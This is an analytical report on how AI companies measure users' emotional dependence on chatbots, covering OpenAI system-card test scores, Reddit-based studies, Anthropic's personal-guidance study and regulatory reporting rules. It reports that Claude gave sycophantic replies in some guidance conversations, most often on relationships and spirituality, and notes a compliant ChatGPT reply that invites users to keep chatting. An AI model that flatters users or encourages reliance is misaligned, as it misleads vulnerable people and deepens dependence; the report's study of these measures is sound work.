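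The scores are also hard to compare over time. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced the test, reported scores of 0.507 for the August version of GPT-5 and 0.976 for the October version. About two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported 0.688 and 0.986 for the same two versions. The August model had not changed, so the test or its grading almost certainly had. Comparing a score from one card with a score from the other could therefore misstate the improvement.

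The GPT-5.1 system card reports early results from A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives some users a new version and others the old one. GPT-5.1 Instant seemed to do slightly worse on emotional reliance than its predecessor, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI notes that these tests can capture shifts in users' behaviour, which tests on fixed conversations cannot. An A/B test already supplies the random assignment that a holdout needs, but to measure drift in what people ask, OpenAI would have to keep the same people in each group for months and score their requests as well as the replies.

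In 2026, OpenAI added tests with simulated users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that these conversations develop in response to the model's replies, and that a grader checks every reply instead of only the last. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives emotional-reliance scores for five successive versions of the everyday model:

| Version | Score | Replies that broke the policy |
|---|---|---|
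| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.987 | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.965 | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.988 | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.989 | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.961 | 3.9% |

All five scores look high, but the failure rate more than tripled between June and August. OpenAI considers the two versions largely comparable on this test and says online experiments showed no increase in undesirable replies. It also described the earlier drop, with the first GPT-5.5 Instant, as not statistically significant. OpenAI may be right, but the card doesn't report how many conversations the test used. If the tripling isn't significant, it could be noise, or the test could be too small to detect a real decline.

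Results also depend on where the prompts come from. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that the new voice model's emotional-reliance score rose from 0.72 to 0.91 on synthetic prompts but fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on recordings of real users. The fall was not statistically significant. OpenAI notes that the recordings often include longer histories and more ambiguous situations. Irene's evening chats would resemble the recordings more than the synthetic prompts.

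Another difficulty is that a reply can comply with the policy and still encourage dependence. The blogger thezvi complains in *GPT 5.5* that the tests check only for policy violations, not whether the reply helps or harms the user. For example, in OpenAI's own example of a good reply, a user says they prefer talking to AI, and ChatGPT recommends human company but then asks what makes these conversations feel easier than talking to people. Platformer points out that this question invites the user to keep chatting.

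OpenAI has methods it could adapt to measure what users ask for. For the GPT-5.5 system card, it took de-identified conversations from ordinary traffic, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and estimated how often those replies broke its policies. This is the replay method on a large scale. A classifier could score the users' messages in the same conversations. OpenAI warns that its estimates sometimes have significant biases.

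OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard called "safety context" that combines information about one person across several chats. In a post on risks that become clear only over time, OpenAI said this work focused on self-harm and harm to others. Extending the safeguard to dependence would be technically possible, but it would be harder to justify monitoring individuals more closely for a less urgent problem.

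### The dispute over denominators

Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* that OpenAI's 1.9% figure for emotional use of ChatGPT cannot show how much such use matters. They analyzed 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, dated December 2022 to November 2025.

In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 1,332 of 4,898 posts expressed frustration with a version of the product, objected to the removal of GPT-4o or complained of lost conversations. At least 406 of those 1,332 posts, or 30.5%, involved emotional engagement.

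The count of 406 posts is fairly generous, since only 164 carried the researchers' label for therapy or companionship. The researchers added the other 242 for reasons such as criticism of emotional limits on the models or grief over a lost conversation. Still, the 164 alone make up 12.3% of the complaints, more than six times the share OpenAI reported among messages.

The two percentages are consistent because one is a share of messages and the other is a share of complaints. Suppose everyone sends the same number of messages, and 10% of users have emotional chats, which make up a fifth of those users' messages. Emotional chats are then 2% of all messages. If those users are four times as likely as others to complain about an update, they will write 31% of the complaints.

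OpenAI's figure is better for estimating how much of ChatGPT's traffic is emotional. The Reddit figure is some evidence of how strongly the people involved feel, but not of how many there are. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and that people post about things that are new to them or that they feel strongly about. The week they chose also followed the removal of a model that many attached users liked, so emotional complaints were probably near their peak.

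*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among users with severe psychological distress, almost half had. These figures count people rather than messages, so they would include someone who asked for such help once in a year of other requests, though that person would hardly affect a share of messages.

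None of these denominators is enough to measure drift, but the Reddit data show that outsiders can sometimes spot a change before a company announces it. Posts about therapy and attachment began to rise soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Dai and colleagues calculate that their monitoring method would have raised an alert by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem.

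### Anthropic and other companies

Anthropic has published detailed snapshots of personal use. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of them, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. This category comes close to measuring dependence because it includes questions that begin "Should I", but it doesn't separate people who want options from people who want a decision.

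Keeping one conversation per user stops heavy users from dominating the results, which is sensible for a snapshot. But it also discards the repeat conversations needed to study how a person's requests change over time. For example, some users may have asked for guidance in March and again in April.

The study also scored Claude's replies for sycophancy. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic reports finding it in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. This breakdown is more useful than a single average because it suggests that people like Irene, who ask about a family quarrel, get flattering replies more often than most. It doesn't show whether those replies make them ask again.

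Researchers at Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta have published the Copilot study, the five-day trial and the test with synthetic personas described earlier. These papers address particular questions and are not regular reports on how a product's users are changing. The evidence above on Character.AI and Replika came from outsiders, who relied on surveys, donated chats and Reddit posts. The firms' own records would be especially informative because many people use these apps specifically for companionship.

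The main company studies compare as follows:

| Disclosure | What it counts | Follows the same people? | Period | Does it measure dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weekly figures | Users and messages | No | A given week | Only emotional attachment |
| OpenAI Signals | Messages | No | 27 months | No |
| OpenAI's system cards | Replies in tests | No | None | Only in the model's replies |
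| OpenAI's study of heavy voice users | Each user's conversations | Yes | 3 months | Partly, through emotional cues |
| Anthropic's guidance study | One conversation per user | No | 2 months | Partly, through requests for advice |
| Microsoft's Copilot study | Each user's conversations | Yes | Up to 6 months | No |

Only the study of heavy voice users both followed people and scored something close to dependence.

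### What regulators ask for

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor the harms of chatbots that act as companions, especially to children and teenagers. The seven were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The Commission used its power to gather information for a study without opening an enforcement case. The responses could give the Commission any internal measurements the companies have of how users' requests change with long use, but the companies don't have to publish their answers.

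California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027. They must report how many times they referred users to crisis services and describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data.

These reports will reveal little about drift. The law requires a count of referrals, and ten referrals could be ten people or one person referred ten times. The count will also rise if a company gains users or makes its detector more sensitive, so a careful company could look worse than a negligent one. The required reports don't cover emotional dependence or isolation.

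Giving researchers access to data would help more than publishing another annual total. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks such as serious harm to mental well-being. This provision covers a chatbot only if the European Commission has designated it as a very large platform or search engine. Even then, researchers would need pseudonymous records that link each person's chats over time, because even the most detailed monthly totals would have the same problem as Signals.

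### Why companies disclose so little

Privacy is the most serious reason. Linking a person's labels over months creates a record of when they were lonely, dependent or suicidal, which is sensitive even without the text of their chats. Anthropic's rule against examining individuals in its research prevents such records.

But companies can reduce this risk without giving up measurement. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes an automated analysis of nearly 40 million interactions that returned only labels and kept no conversation content. That work included the heavy voice users, so OpenAI has already followed individuals without having people read their chats. A company could do the same for a sample of consenting users, delete the links after a fixed period and publish only totals for large groups. People who agree may differ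 from people who refuse, but even a biased panel would show changes in individuals that a weekly share cannot.

Companies also worry that readers will misunderstand their figures. OpenAI warns that small differences in how rare events are measured can have a large effect on the result, and that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones. The concern is justified, since Platformer described 1.2 million people as "developing" a bond, which implies change over time, when the figure covered only a single period.

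Publishing less doesn't solve that problem, because people are left quoting a share from October 2025 for a product whose default model has changed several times since. It would be better to publish the error rates and score old and new conversations with the same frozen classifier. OpenAI has also said that emotional use is concentrated in a small group and may not be noticeable in platform-wide averages, which is a good reason to report on that group separately.

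Companies may also have self-interested reasons for what they disclose. OpenAI faces a group of lawsuits in California over ChatGPT and mental health, and plaintiffs could use evidence that people become more dependent over time. A company also profits when people rely on its product, so it has little incentive to look for a point where reliance becomes harmful. OpenAI hasn't given either reason, and there is no direct evidence that they explain what it publishes.

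An independent team working inside a company's systems could address several of these concerns. It could choose the sample, run a frozen classifier, check a set of labels by hand with users' consent, and publish totals without taking any chats out of those systems. The company should agree in advance not to block unfavourable results. Outsiders would still have to trust that the records were complete, but the company would no longer decide which figures to release.
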